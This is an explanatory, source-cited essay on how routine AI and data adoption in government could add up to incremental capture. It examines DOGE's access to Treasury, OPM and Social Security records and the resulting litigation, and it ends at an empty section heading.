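# How routine AI adoption in government could lead to incremental capture

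## What does it mean for routine AI adoption to capture a government?

Governments use artificial intelligence for ordinary office work, such as screening benefit claims for fraud, matching tax records, summarizing case files and drafting letters. Agencies often adopt these tools one at a time to cut a particular cost or delay, and usually the choice doesn't affect who holds power. The worry is that these choices could together lead to incremental capture, in which a small group gains lasting control of what a government does through many small steps that weaken others' power to block or reverse it. This is a hypothesis, and it could fail at several points.

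"Lasting" excludes the ordinary advantage of being in office. A president can order an agency to change its priorities, but the next president can reverse the order. "Others" covers everyone whose refusal can normally stop or undo a policy: courts, legislators, auditors, career officials and, at elections, voters. After any series of steps, we can therefore check whether these people can still find out what the government is doing, halt it, and restore the earlier arrangement without intolerable disruption.

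### Coups, captured regulators and bad administration

Incremental capture can happen without any illegal act, and it may be impossible to date, whereas a coup is illegal and usually happens on a known day. In *On Democratic Backsliding*, Bermeo (2016) defines coups as illegal attempts by military or other state elites to oust a sitting executive. She also describes the executive coup, in which a freely elected leader suspends the constitution outright to amass power in one sweep.

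Regulatory capture is narrower than the capture of a government. It happens when an industry comes to steer the agency that is supposed to police it, perhaps through lobbying or because officials hope for jobs in the industry later. A banking regulator that favors banks still has no say over who receives a pension. The two ideas overlap when an industry sells systems that the government runs on, since the supplier may then have leverage even over agencies that do not regulate it.

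Ordinary bad administration is the hardest to distinguish from capture, because the same software can be an instance of either. Suppose a benefits system wrongly cuts off thousands of people. If nobody can direct the errors, and a court or a new minister can switch the system off, this is a serious failure, but no one has gained control. It looks more like capture if one office can quietly change the criteria and the people affected have no working appeal. Because harm alone doesn't prove capture, proving it takes evidence about who can steer the system and who can stop it.

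The captor could be a sitting president or prime minister, a faction within the executive, such as a budget office or a team of political appointees with database credentials, or a vendor whose product an agency can no longer do without. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) focuses on and formally models a successor who inherits systems that an earlier, well-meaning government built. Peterson calls the danger within-form erosion, which means weakening checks through actions that each pass the required legal and administrative review.

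Capture can happen without any of these captors having planned it. The officials who buy a fraud-detection tool may want only to detect fraud, and whoever later finds another use for it may have had no part in buying it. Peterson cites early studies which found that generative AI often enters public bodies from the bottom up, under uneven rules, which is hard to reconcile with a single plan.

### Three accounts of lawful erosion

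The idea that a democracy can lose its checks by legal means predates the current interest in AI. Bermeo classified the ways in which democracies decay and showed that some have become rarer and others more common. Elected leaders carried out five executive coups in the 1990s, and between 2000 and 2013 Niger was the only democracy to suffer one. It is now more common for elected executives to weaken the checks on their own power one by one, usually through legal channels, which Bermeo calls executive aggrandizement. Each change is made by a vote or an elected official's decree, so the leader can present it as the will of the people.

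In *Stealth Authoritarianism*, Varol (2015) defines the term as the use, for anti-democratic ends, of legal mechanisms that also exist in respectable democracies. By "anti-democratic", Varol means making it harder for power to pass from one party to another. Libel suits, tax audits and surveillance laws can all serve this purpose. Because democracies have the same laws, observers struggle to distinguish abuse from legitimate use.

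*Autocratic Legalism* (Scheppele, 2018) describes leaders who combine an electoral mandate with constitutional and legal change to advance an illiberal agenda. Its main case is Hungary after 2010, where the government, among many other measures, lowered the retirement age for judges. Because the most senior judges also held the leadership posts, this opened nearly half of the lower-court presidencies to new appointees.

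One of Varol's examples is especially relevant here because the lawful step was creating a data system. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, had blacklisted Russia as a haven for financial crime. To get off the list, Russia had to set up a financial intelligence unit, and the Task Force's standards called for such units to have access to the widest possible range of financial, administrative and law-enforcement information. Russia passed the laws and created the Financial Monitoring Service, which was staffed with KGB veterans and under Vladimir Putin's formal control. The head of the service described the job as "to know everything about everybody." The Task Force later called the unit "exemplary", but according to Varol, it had collected sensitive information on Putin's opponents from the start, for blackmail or for prosecution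 on charges such as tax evasion.

Varol takes nearly all of this from a single 2013 commentary by Clifford Gaddy and William Partlett, so the account of how Putin used the unit is thinly sourced. But the formal history alone shows that an outside reviewer with high standards asked for the system, inspected it and approved it, under criteria that evidently did not rule out a unit that answered to one man.

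None of these works is about AI. Their central cases involve leaders who wanted more power and often had large majorities to help them get it; Scheppele speaks of "constitutional malice". The works are good evidence that determined people can gain control by combining lawful measures, but much weaker evidence that control can build up unintentionally while everyone involved is focused on routine goals such as shorter processing times.

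### The argument, premise by premise

Applied to AI and government data, the argument runs as follows.

1. Each step has a sufficient local justification. Usually this is a modernization justification: the claim that a change is needed for efficiency, fraud control, better service or newer technology.
2. Courts, auditors and legislators review the steps one at a time.
3. The steps strengthen one another, so that together they confer more power than a reviewer would find by examining each alone and adding up the results.
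4. Reversal gets harder as the steps accumulate.

If all four hold, a series of steps can give a small group lasting control of the state, even though no single step looks like a seizure of power.

The claim about justification is partly empirical, since one can measure whether a tool reduces fraud, and partly a judgment about whether that reduction is worth the access the tool requires. In any case, governments face real pressure to modernize. Peterson points to strained budgets, public debt, frustration with red tape, and services that remain expensive because they are labor-intensive.

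The other three premises are empirical. Scheppele gives an example that bears on two of them, piecemeal review and mutual strengthening. American states gerrymander their electoral districts, but they do so in fifty separate processes and must keep districts nearly equal in population. Germany lets district sizes vary by up to 15 percent either side of the average, but allocates party-list seats so that the overall result matches the national vote. A government that combines American gerrymandering with Germany's unequal districts, without either country's safeguards, can steal an election. If anyone objects to either rule, the government can reply that a well-regarded democracy has the same one. The example shows that rules can combine this way in electoral law, but whether databases and decision software do too needs separate evidence.

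Opponents also struggle to respond to a series of small changes. *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (Haggard and Kaufman, 2021), a study of sixteen cases, concludes that incremental abuses "divide and disorient oppositions". Bermeo observes that changes to district boundaries or registration procedures may seem too arcane to bring people into the streets. Clauses in a data-sharing agreement are presumably no more likely to prompt protests.

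The record on reversal is mixed. At the end of 2015, Bermeo argued that power "can be clawed back" as long as some electoral competition survives, and cited Venezuela, where the opposition had just won a supermajority in the legislature. Less than three years later, Scheppele judged that Venezuela had completely ceased to be a democracy. Ecuador, Bermeo's other hopeful example, did better. President Rafael Correa accepted the failure of an attempt to stay in office, and an election went ahead. The paired case studies in *Democracy in Trouble* suggest that recovery depends a good deal on the incumbent's mistakes. Democracies survived where the incumbent made serious blunders and lost office as a result, and broke down where incumbents largely avoided or contained such errors.

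Even if every premise is true, it follows only that capture can happen. The steps might strengthen one another only slightly, or reversing them might be expensive but still something a new government could easily afford. For capture to happen, someone also has to be in a position to use the accumulated power, and the remaining checks have to fail.

### Five kinds of step

Five kinds of step recur in discussions of AI and government data. All of them have respectable uses.

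- A data-access grant is permission for a person or team to read, copy or change records in a government system; agencies usually justify it by the need to find fraud or repair old software, and it could let the holder look up an opponent or alter someone's official status.
- Linked databases are record systems joined so that one query returns what several agencies hold on a person, which helps to stop duplicate payments and could also give whoever runs the query a profile that no single agency could compile.
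- An automated decision is a ruling on a person's benefits, status or liability that software makes or largely determines; the attraction is speed and consistency, and the power goes to whoever sets the criteria, since one edit could change the result in millions of cases.
- Replacing civil servants with software saves salaries and shortens queues, but it could also remove the people who would have questioned, delayed or refused an improper order.
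- Reliance on one vendor spares an agency the trouble of making rival products work together, and if it turns into vendor lock-in, meaning dependence on a supplier that has become too costly or slow to replace, the supplier could gain a say in what the agency is able to do.

### The Department of Government Efficiency

The fullest recent test of these ideas in the United States is the dispute over the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE. President Donald Trump created DOGE, which was never a cabinet department despite its name, by executive order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his new term. The order, *Establishing and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency"* (2025), gives its purpose as "modernizing Federal technology and software to maximize governmental efficiency and productivity." The businessman Elon Musk led DOGE in practice until he left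 Washington at the end of May 2025, although the White House denied that he was making the decisions.

DOGE had several parts, which matters for deciding when it ended. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, describes the parts in *DOGE* (2026). The order renamed the U.S. Digital Service, a technology unit dating from 2014, as the U.S. DOGE Service and made it a free-standing unit within the Executive Office of the President. It also created a temporary organization inside that service, set to expire on July 4, 2026. Other DOGE teams worked within the agencies.

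Under four executive orders from January and February 2025, DOGE staff were to help agencies' networks and systems work together, advise on hiring while agencies prepared large staff cuts, take part in a review of regulations, and help each agency build a central system recording every contract and grant payment. None of this requires AI, but the orders put joining systems and shrinking the workforce under one efficiency program. AI tools that replace clerical judgment depend on joined systems and give agencies a reason to cut staff. As part of this work, DOGE staff sought access to sensitive federal records, and most of the litigation is about that access.

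Accounts differ on when DOGE ended. In November 2025 Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human-resources agency, told Reuters that DOGE "doesn't exist." Reuters' *Exclusive-DOGE 'doesn't exist' with eight months left on its charter* (2025) reported that it had disbanded early. The following month two federal employees told Fortune (2025) that it was still active. Mion (2026), in *DOGE website deactivates after reaching self-termination deadline*, dates the formal shutdown to July 4, 2026, the date set in the order, and notes that DOGE claimed $215 billion in savings, far short of its original goals.

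These reports can be reconciled. GAO identified 206 DOGE personnel who had held posts in the Executive Office of the President, at least 128 of whom had left those posts by the end of January 2026. That fits Kupor's description of a central body that had broken up, though some of those who left may have kept working at agencies. The temporary organization then expired on schedule, but the U.S. DOGE Service remained because nothing in the order ends it. One of its officials told FedScoop, a news site covering federal technology, in April 2026 that it was adding staff.

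The Office of Government Ethics told GAO, Congress's auditor, that it has no plans to review the U.S. DOGE Service's ethics program in the next four years, citing the end of the temporary organization. The Executive Office of the President did not give GAO the training records and financial disclosures it asked for, and ten of 25 agencies had not supplied the information it requested. The gaps don't show misconduct, but they meant GAO could not establish every post these people held.

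### The Privacy Act of 1974

The main statute in the disputes over DOGE's access is the Privacy Act, which Congress passed after the Watergate scandal amid concern about government files on citizens. The Act covers records about individuals that a federal agency retrieves by name, Social Security number or another identifier. Its basic rule is that an agency may not disclose such a record to any person or other agency unless the individual has asked for the disclosure or agreed to it in writing.

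The ban has several exceptions. One permits "routine uses" that an agency has announced in advance and that are compatible with the purpose for which it collected the record. Another, the need-to-know exception, lets an agency show records to its own officers and employees who need them to do their jobs, and without it claims examiners could not open files.

The need-to-know exception applies only if a person works for the agency that holds the record and needs that particular record for their duties. Neither condition was easy to assess for DOGE. Its personnel included employees, volunteers and staff on loan from one agency to another, so it was not always clear which agency employed them. The Act also sets no numerical limit on the records that a single duty can justify opening. A caseworker might need one person's file, while an official told to look for fraud across a whole program can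 claim to need every file in it.

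## What access did DOGE get to federal data, and how was it justified?

The executive order that created DOGE directed agency heads to give the U.S. DOGE Service "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records, software and IT systems. Agencies had to turn that instruction into permissions for particular people. Saying that DOGE "had access" to a system doesn't specify what those permissions allowed each person to do.

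### What an access grant confers

- Read-only access lets a user look at records without changing them, which is enough to find out an opponent's income or a journalist's home address.
- Copying is sometimes a separate permission, though a user who can read a record can often export or print it too. Once the copy is somewhere else, the original system no longer logs who looks at it.
- Write access lets a user add, alter or delete records. In a payment system that could mean changing the amount of a payment, and in a benefits system it could mean marking a living person as dead.
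- Administrator access is control over the system itself. An administrator can typically open accounts for other people, change their permissions, install software and decide what the system monitors.

Revoking a user's access doesn't retrieve a spreadsheet they have already emailed or a database they have already copied. A court can order people to delete their copies, as a judge did in the Social Security case in March 2025, but ensuring that every copy is deleted requires knowing where they all are.

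### The Treasury payment systems

The Bureau of the Fiscal Service, part of the Treasury Department, makes most of the federal government's payments. In fiscal year 2025 it made nearly 1.3 billion payments worth over $6 trillion, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Fiscal Service's Sensitive Payment Systems' Controls are Generally Adequate* (2026). Two DOGE employees at Treasury worked with the bureau's systems early in 2025. GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026) gives the fullest account of what they could do in those systems, and calls them employee A and employee B.

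Between January 31 and February 3, 2025, the bureau gave Employee B's personal account access to three systems: one that screens payment files before disbursement, one in which agencies certify the payments they want made, and one that produces accounting reports. The first two held personal information. Employee B could view, copy and print the data, and could read copies of the source code for three payment systems.

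The bureau also mistakenly gave employee B write access to the certification system for about a day. Officials blamed a confusing request that the requester had amended several times, with the final entry asking for "read/write" access. Employee B changed nothing and, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General, first opened the database on February 5, after staff had corrected the error. Employee B resigned the next day, and the bureau closed the account.

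Employee A, a senior adviser, had no account but could ask bureau staff to open any payment system and show the data on their screens. GAO calls this "over the shoulder" access. It is the hardest kind of access to audit. The system's logs were not linked to employee A, so the bureau cannot say which systems this person saw.

Treasury had approved two projects for the team. One was to understand how money flows through the payment systems and find efficiencies. The other was to flag foreign aid payments for the State Department to review, because the president had ordered a reassessment of that aid.

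The one known improper disclosure came from the second kind of work. Employee A asked a bureau staff member for a spreadsheet of payments by USAID, the foreign aid agency, and passed it to employee B. On January 30, employee B emailed it without approval to two DOGE staff at the General Services Administration. The file contained the names of more than 350 people and the amounts paid to them. GAO describes the file as unencrypted; the inspector general says employee B set a password but did not encrypt it properly. The bureau's software for catching leaks mainly checked for personal data leaving the government, so it missed a file going to another agency. Staff found the email only when they examined employee B's laptop after the resignation.

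GAO found that the bureau had fully implemented only five of 14 security controls for DOGE staff with access, but the inspector general judged its controls "generally adequate" because it had followed its procedures for granting and removing access for 19 of 20 users. The exception was a Treasury employee who had not gone through the bureau's normal onboarding or received its rules of behavior before getting access, which matches GAO's description of employee B. The findings are compatible if the procedures worked for ordinary staff but failed for someone who came in outside the normal process. GAO made six recommendations in April 2026 and reported in September that the bureau had not implemented them.

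### Personnel records and other agencies

The Office of Personnel Management keeps records on the federal workforce, including Social Security numbers and job histories. The same modernization order was the general justification for DOGE's access to these records. Courts moved to revoke DOGE's access at this office, Treasury and the Department of Education, according to Michigan Public's *The Trump administration admits even more ways DOGE accessed sensitive personal data* (2026).

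GAO, Congress's auditor, has not been able to establish the level of access at many other agencies. It asked six of them in a review it published on September 29, 2026. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Department of Education, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and the Securities and Exchange Commission reported that their DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems in total. These systems handled contracts, grants, personnel and finances, and contained personal information. The four agencies didn't give GAO enough detail to tell whether team members could view or modify that information. The Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not answer GAO's questions about access.

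Some of the reported access was limited. The Education Department told senators in February 2025 that its DOGE team was looking for savings in contracts and that one employee had access to two internal systems for that purpose. At the National Labor Relations Board, GAO found no evidence that DOGE staff had used, between April 16 and July 25, 2025, any of the personnel systems they had asked to see.

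### Social Security and the government's case

The Social Security Administration (SSA) holds some of the most complete records on people in the United States. Its central file, the Numident, contains what people submit when they apply for a Social Security card: name, date and place of birth, citizenship, race and ethnicity, address, and their parents' names and Social Security numbers. About ten DOGE representatives worked at the agency in early 2025, and on February 21 unions and a retirees' group sued over their access.

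Officials set out the government's three-part case in sworn declarations on March 12. The Justice Department later quoted the declarations in a court notice, which the plaintiffs' lawyer, Swift (2026), attached to a letter to the appeals court.

The government's first justification was that the team worked for the Social Security Administration (SSA). It distinguished the "SSA DOGE Team" from the U.S. DOGE Service in the White House, which it said had never had access to SSA's record systems. The distinction matters because the Privacy Act's need-to-know exception covers an agency's own staff.

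Officials also argued that the team needed the data. The team's goal was "to detect fraud, waste and abuse in SSA programs" and recommend action, and the president had ordered it to modernize technology. One concern was payments connected with people who had died, according to a news report reposted by Rep. Larson's office.

Finally, the government relied on existing safeguards. It said all team members had completed privacy and ethics training, and those on loan from elsewhere had signed agreements not to disclose information without authorization. The agency continuously monitored its network and tracked each user's access. Officials said its safeguards prevented anyone from integrating private servers with its systems.

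The argument about fraud and error has some substance. While auditing Treasury, its Office of Inspector General learned that more than 560,000 payments, worth about $23 billion, had gone out over two months with obviously invalid taxpayer numbers. Such payments aren't necessarily improper, but without a valid number the bureau can't check whether the payee owes the government money.

It is less clear that finding them requires broad access. The auditors got this figure by asking the bureau to run a query. A narrow query can work for auditors who already suspect a particular flaw, but a team that is still exploring may need to see more. That is a stronger reason to grant broad access at the start of a project, perhaps to data with the names removed, than to keep it afterward.

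### The copy in the cloud

Charles Borges became Social Security's chief data officer in January 2025. On August 26 his lawyers sent his allegations to Congress and to the Office of Special Counsel, which handles whistleblower complaints, and he resigned three days later. The Government Accountability Project's *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Charles Borges* (2025) cites internal emails and forms for many of its claims and relies on what colleagues told Borges for others.

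Borges's main allegation concerns a live copy of the Numident. On June 10, days after the Supreme Court lifted an injunction against DOGE's access, a DOGE-affiliated employee asked for a cloud environment that could hold the data. The purpose was to improve how the agency exchanges data. Borges did not consider such a project dangerous if it had proper security. By the next day, the team wanted full administrator access to the environment.

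A career official sent back a risk assessment on June 12. The agency's infrastructure division normally administers its cloud systems. The official warned that if the developers did so themselves, they could make the data publicly accessible or install services the government had not approved. The official also warned that unauthorized access to the Numident would have a "catastrophic impact", and recommended using something other than live data, involving the infrastructure division, and getting a formal security authorization first.

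A staff report from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee cites the same agency's internal estimate that the chance of a catastrophic breach was between 35 and 65 percent. A range that wide looks more like a band on a scoring form than a calculated forecast, so it probably shouldn't be read as a literal probability.

Officials granted the administrator access on June 24 but held back the data while they worked out how to monitor it. The next day they asked Michael Russo, a former chief information officer whom the disclosure describes as DOGE-affiliated, about the transfer, and he approved it. On July 15 Aram Moghaddassi, who had joined the agency as a DOGE engineer and had since become its chief information officer, signed a provisional authorization. He wrote, "I have determined the business need is higher than the security risk," and accepted all the risks.

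According to Borges, Moghaddassi also owned the cloud accounts. If so, the official who accepted the risk on the agency's behalf was in charge of the system that created it. Borges was told that nobody outside the former DOGE group could see what code was running on the data. His job required full visibility into such systems, but he says he lacked it here. He also learned that the agency's lawyers had advised staff not to answer his questions.

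Borges did not allege that anyone had stolen the data. He described a risk of harm and the loss of any independent record of who had used the copy. The agency's later account of its safeguards does little to address either concern. In a letter to the Senate Finance Committee, Commissioner Bisignano (2026) wrote that the agency assesses a system's security controls before the system uses any information, and that changes made within weeks of his arrival in May 2025 had tightened control. But the events Borges described took place after he arrived, in June and July, and he does not discuss the cloud copy in the letter.

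### The corrections of January 2026

On January 16, 2026, the Justice Department told the district court that several of the government's earlier statements about Social Security needed correcting. The Social Security Administration had found the problems in records it reviewed from October 2025 onward, and had alerted the department's lawyers on December 10. Vladeck, a legal commentator, counts six material misrepresentations among the statements corrected in the filing. The government maintains that the agency believed each statement at the time.

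Several corrections concern the temporary restraining order of March 20, 2025, which barred the team from personal data until the judge could hold a fuller hearing. On March 24 the acting commissioner declared that the agency had revoked all such access. This was true by about noon, before the declaration reached the court, but one team member had been searching the Numident until about 9:30 that morning. The Government Accountability Project had made the more serious allegation that staff received instructions on the evening of March 21 to restore access for two DOGE employees, with wider privileges than before. The notice does not mention these instructions, though the morning searches are consistent with the allegation that some access had survived or returned.

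The agency also granted new access after the order. One team member had permission to see personal data in ten parts of the data warehouse from March 26 to April 2 but never used it. From April 9 to June 11, another had a call-center profile that could display personal data. The agency doesn't know whether that person viewed any.

Another correction involves an email sent on March 3, before the restraining order. A team member sent the Department of Homeland Security an encrypted file and copied Steve Davis, a senior adviser at DOGE's temporary organization, and a DOGE-affiliated employee at the Labor Department. The agency believes the file held the names and addresses of about 1,000 people. It had approved the release of some data to Homeland Security, so the main problem is probably that the file also went to the other two recipients. The agency has not been able to open the file, and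 it is unclear whether Davis or the Labor Department employee had the password.

From March 7 to March 17, team members also shared data through links on a server run by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. The agency had not approved Cloudflare for storing its data and did not learn of the practice until its later review. It cannot determine what the team shared or whether the data is still on the server. On March 12, while the sharing was under way, officials swore that the agency monitored its network continuously and tracked access to its records. The government says that statement is still accurate, although the monitoring did not alert the agency to the sharing.

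The last main correction concerns the purpose of the work. In March 2025 a political advocacy group asked two team members to analyze state voter rolls it had acquired. The group's stated aim was to find evidence of voter fraud and overturn election results in certain states. One of the two signed a "Voter Data Agreement" as a Social Security employee and returned it on March 24. The agreement had not gone through the agency's data exchange review, and the agency has no evidence that anyone outside the team knew about it. In December the agency made two referrals to the Office of Special Counsel under the Hatch Act, which restricts political activity by federal employees.

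Bisignano identified the signer of the agreement as the agency's former acting chief information officer, a senior official who left in June 2025.

The January filing supports part of what Borges said about March, but it does not mention the cloud copy. American Oversight, a group that sues for government records, goes too far when its newsletter *What Did DOGE Do With Your Data?* describes the filing as "seemingly" confirming his allegations about that copy.

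### What remains unknown

No public evidence shows that Social Security data reached the advocacy group, though emails suggest that the group might have wanted team members to match the data with voter rolls. Bisignano reported that the agency found no transfer after searching its electronic records, reviewing a year of emails and making forensic copies of the hardware used by the people involved. This is meaningful evidence against a transfer, but it isn't conclusive because the agency still can't say what the team put on Cloudflare.

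The Washington Post (2026) reported a separate allegation, made in an anonymous complaint, that a former DOGE member had told colleagues he took Social Security data with him on a thumb drive when he left government. His lawyer denied any wrongdoing, and neither the Social Security Administration nor his new employer found evidence for the claim. The agency's inspector general opened an investigation and informed the leaders of four congressional committees, according to the Associated Press. Senators had also asked the inspector general to examine Borges's disclosures, in November 2025 and again in a February 2026 letter published by Sen. Gillibrand's office (2026). The inspector general does not appear to have published findings on either matter.

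American Oversight sued in November 2026 for records that might fill some of these gaps. It wants emails from senior Social Security officials and DOGE members about the Numident, the cloud environments and the risk assessments, as well as emails and texts that mention thumb drives.

### Stated purposes and documented uses

Much of the Social Security team's work may have been what the government said it was. The Justice Department told the court in January 2026 that its description of that work was "largely still accurate". Part of the work was a search for fraud, which seems to have gone poorly. *The Untold Saga of What Happened When DOGE Stormed Social Security* (Hager, 2025) reports agency officials saying that the team was trying to prove the fraud that Musk and Trump had already proclaimed, and did not seem to know how to do it.

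Other documented uses had little to do with benefit fraud. In April 2025 Moghaddassi sent the acting commissioner a list of 6,300 immigrants whose permission to stay in the country had been revoked that day. He said they were on the terrorist watch list or had FBI criminal records, but the list included eight minors, according to the Government Accountability Project, citing The New York Times. The Times also reported that Social Security was listing thousands of migrants as dead to push them to leave. Whatever his own permissions were, Moghaddassi could ask an official with authority over the records to act.

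The clearest shift in purpose was toward elections. On March 15 Moghaddassi, who was working at both Social Security and Homeland Security, wrote that access to a Homeland Security database of immigration status was "absolutely critical" to detect "fraud and improper payments". Later that week he asked the Florida governor's office for voter registration and voting data to check for voter fraud, according to emails obtained by American Oversight and reported by Michigan Public. Court filings had described the job of another DOGE associate, the investor Antonio Gracias, as work on death records and improper payments, but at a rally on March 30 he claimed that matching Social Security data with voter rolls had turned up noncitizens who had voted. By the end of April he said that DOGE had referred 57 people for prosecution, who "may or may not have voted."

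"Fraud" can mean a false benefit claim or an illegal vote, and staff given data to look for one could use it to look for the other. On March 25, the day after the team member returned the Voter Data Agreement, Trump signed an order directing Homeland Security and DOGE to review state voter lists. The order made checking voter rolls part of DOGE's official work after some of its staff had already begun to pursue it.

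## What have the courts decided about DOGE's access?

The clearest ruling against DOGE's access came on October 20, 2026, when a federal judge in New York decided that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) had broken the Privacy Act. The Social Security case went to the Supreme Court and then returned to the lower courts, where in June 2026 the two sides were still disputing what evidence the government had to hand over. Most other rulings decided only whether DOGE could keep its access while a lawsuit went on.

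Rulings on DOGE's access usually concern whether to grant a preliminary injunction, which restrains a party while the judge is still deciding the case. To get one, plaintiffs must show that they will probably win, that they will probably suffer irreparable harm without it, that the balance of hardship favors them, and that the injunction would serve the public interest. A court can therefore deny an injunction to plaintiffs with the better legal argument if it thinks it can repair the harm later.

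Only individuals can sue under the Privacy Act, and judges in New York and Washington dismissed the unions' claims under it. The unions relied instead on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside agency decisions that violate other laws.

### The Social Security case

Ellen Hollander, a federal district judge in Maryland, restricted the DOGE team's access to Social Security records on March 20, 2025, a month after two unions and a retirees' group sued. She agreed that rooting out fraud serves the public, but found that the government had not explained why the team needed identifiable records on nearly everyone to do it. She wrote that the team was "essentially engaged in a fishing expedition." On April 17 she replaced this temporary order with a preliminary injunction. The injunction still let trained and vetted staff work with anonymized data, according to MeriTalk, a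 news site on government technology.

The government asked for a stay, an order that suspends a lower court's ruling while a higher court hears an appeal. The Fourth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Maryland, refused on April 30. Bloomberg Government's *Split 4th Cir. Upholds DOGE Social Security Access Restrictions* (2025) quotes Judge Robert King's finding that the team had more access than all but the agency's "most experienced and trusted" employees.

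The Supreme Court granted the stay on June 6. Its short, unsigned order listed the factors that govern stays and concluded that the team could have the records it wanted for its work, but did not explain how the factors applied to the facts. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, and Justice Elena Kagan would also have refused the stay. Jackson argued that the government had not shown what it would lose by waiting, while the stay put millions of people's privacy at risk before any court had settled whether the access was lawful. Based on the dates in Democracy Forward's *Motion for Discovery* (2026), which the plaintiffs' lawyers filed, Hollander's two orders had been in force for 78 days.

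The appeal took ten more months. All 15 participating judges of the Fourth Circuit heard it together, and on April 10, 2026 they voted nine to six to cancel the injunction in *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration* (2026). But the government did not win on every point. A different majority, also of nine judges, agreed that the plaintiffs had probably suffered the kind of injury that entitles someone to sue. Only Judges Toby Heytens, Albert Diaz and Pamela Harris were in both majorities.

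Those three thought that the plaintiffs had not shown irreparable harm. The other six who voted to cancel the injunction joined an opinion by Judge Julius Richardson. Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Limits on Social Security Data Access Vacated on Appeal* (2026) reports Richardson's argument that the Supreme Court, by granting the stay, must have predicted that the government would win this appeal, and that the prediction bound the lower court. Judge James Wynn replied that such interim orders do not establish governing law. News reports of a majority ruling on irreparable harm are slightly misleading, since only three judges signed that part of the opinion.

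The judges also disagreed about which facts to use. Three months earlier, the Justice Department had corrected several of its statements about the team's handling of data. Heytens called the admissions "alarming" but held that the court had to judge the injunction on the record Hollander had when she issued it. King wanted to use the corrected record. He wrote that judges should no longer give the government "any benefit of the doubt", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appellate Judges Trade Barbs Over Supreme Court Emergency Docket*. Heytens's approach is normal for an appeal, but it meant that the government won on a record it had since admitted was wrong.

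Hollander had postponed discovery, in which each side can demand documents and sworn answers from the other, until the appeal was over. She allowed it on April 14 in an order in *AFSCME v. Social Security Administration* (2026), quoting the appeals court's remarks about the new evidence. The Social Security Administration argued in its *Defendants' Motion to Rescind or Stay the Court's April 14 Order* (2026) that it no longer had a DOGE team and that the complaint was about the decision to grant access, not any misuse of the data. Hollander (2026) denied the motion in *AFSCME v. Social Security Administration* on June 26, sixteen months after the plaintiffs sued.

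### The personnel records case

OPM's systems hold records on tens of millions of current and former federal employees and job applicants. According to Judge Denise Cote's *Opinion and Order* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, OPM gave 17 DOGE staff and three of its own leaders immediate, sweeping access to those systems, beginning on Inauguration Day.

Unions and individual workers sued on February 11, 2025, and asked for an emergency order three days later. The government proposed going straight to a request for a preliminary injunction, and the workers agreed. This avoided arguing the same points twice, but it meant that Cote did not hold a hearing until May 29. She ruled for the workers on June 9, in *American Federation of Government Employees v. U.S. Office of Personnel Management* (2025), and issued the injunction on June 20.

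Her ruling came three days after the Supreme Court's stay in the Social Security case. She found that nobody had demonstrated a credible need for the access. According to Privacy Daily's *District Judge Rules DOGE Lacks Need for Access to OPM Data* (2025), she thought it "especially unlikely" that any DOGE staff had ever needed administrator rights. The injunction blocked their access to the records. Doubleday's *Judge orders OPM to submit DOGE access report* (2025) reports that it also gave OPM two weeks to report how it was complying with the Privacy Act and four weeks to report what access DOGE staff had.

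The government then argued that the case was moot, meaning that there was no longer a live dispute to decide. It said that only five DOGE staff still worked at OPM, that none of them could see the workers' data, and that OPM had adopted permanent new safeguards. On December 19, 2025, Cote refused to end the case. A defendant who stops a practice after being sued must show that it is unlikely to resume, and she thought OPM could drop its new policies once the case ended. Adding procedures also could not answer whether OPM had broken the law "in spite of its procedures", the question she is quoted asking in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Must Face Lawsuit Over DOGE Data Access*.

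On October 20, 2026, Cote granted the workers summary judgment, a ruling made without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. In *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful*, Trujillo (2026) writes that OPM had violated the Privacy Act's limit on disclosing records and its requirement to keep them secure. Trujillo is one of the workers' lawyers and works at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group.

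Cote also rejected a new argument that the case was moot because the temporary DOGE organization had expired in July. The rest of the program had not expired, so she concluded that a repeat was less likely but still possible. She added that OPM's improvements seemed timed to deadlines in the lawsuit, according to FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* (2026).

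For incremental capture, the most important part of the ruling is its treatment of the modernization justification. The government never explained why DOGE needed identifiable information when earlier modernization projects had managed without it. Cote also wrote that the record did not support a finding that a modernization agenda had prompted OPM to grant the access at all. That is a stronger conclusion than finding that a sincere project went too far. However, the government did little to contest this point. Rogelberg (2026), in *Judge*, quotes Cote as saying that the defendants "barely defend" the legality of the access and rely on later events instead. Perhaps they had no better explanation, or perhaps their lawyers thought mootness was the easier argument to win.

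The workers' successful claim was about what OPM did with its records. They lost their claim that DOGE had acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal authority, by seeking those records. In a separate case in Washington, Judge John Bates rejected a similar claim because the unions could not identify a specific, mandatory law that DOGE itself had violated.

As of late October, Cote had held OPM's decision unlawful but had not decided what else to order. The workers want DOGE staff to delete any copies they still have, according to Federal News Network's *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (2026). In EFF's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), they also asked Cote to stop OPM from giving employees access to records on the ground that the employees "need to be prepared" for future events. The government replied that no DOGE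 staff can still see the workers' records, that OPM found no evidence that anyone extracted or improperly shared them, and that no further order is necessary, according to The Dispute Index's *OPM's DOGE data access broke the Privacy Act, judge rules* (2026).

### The other challenges

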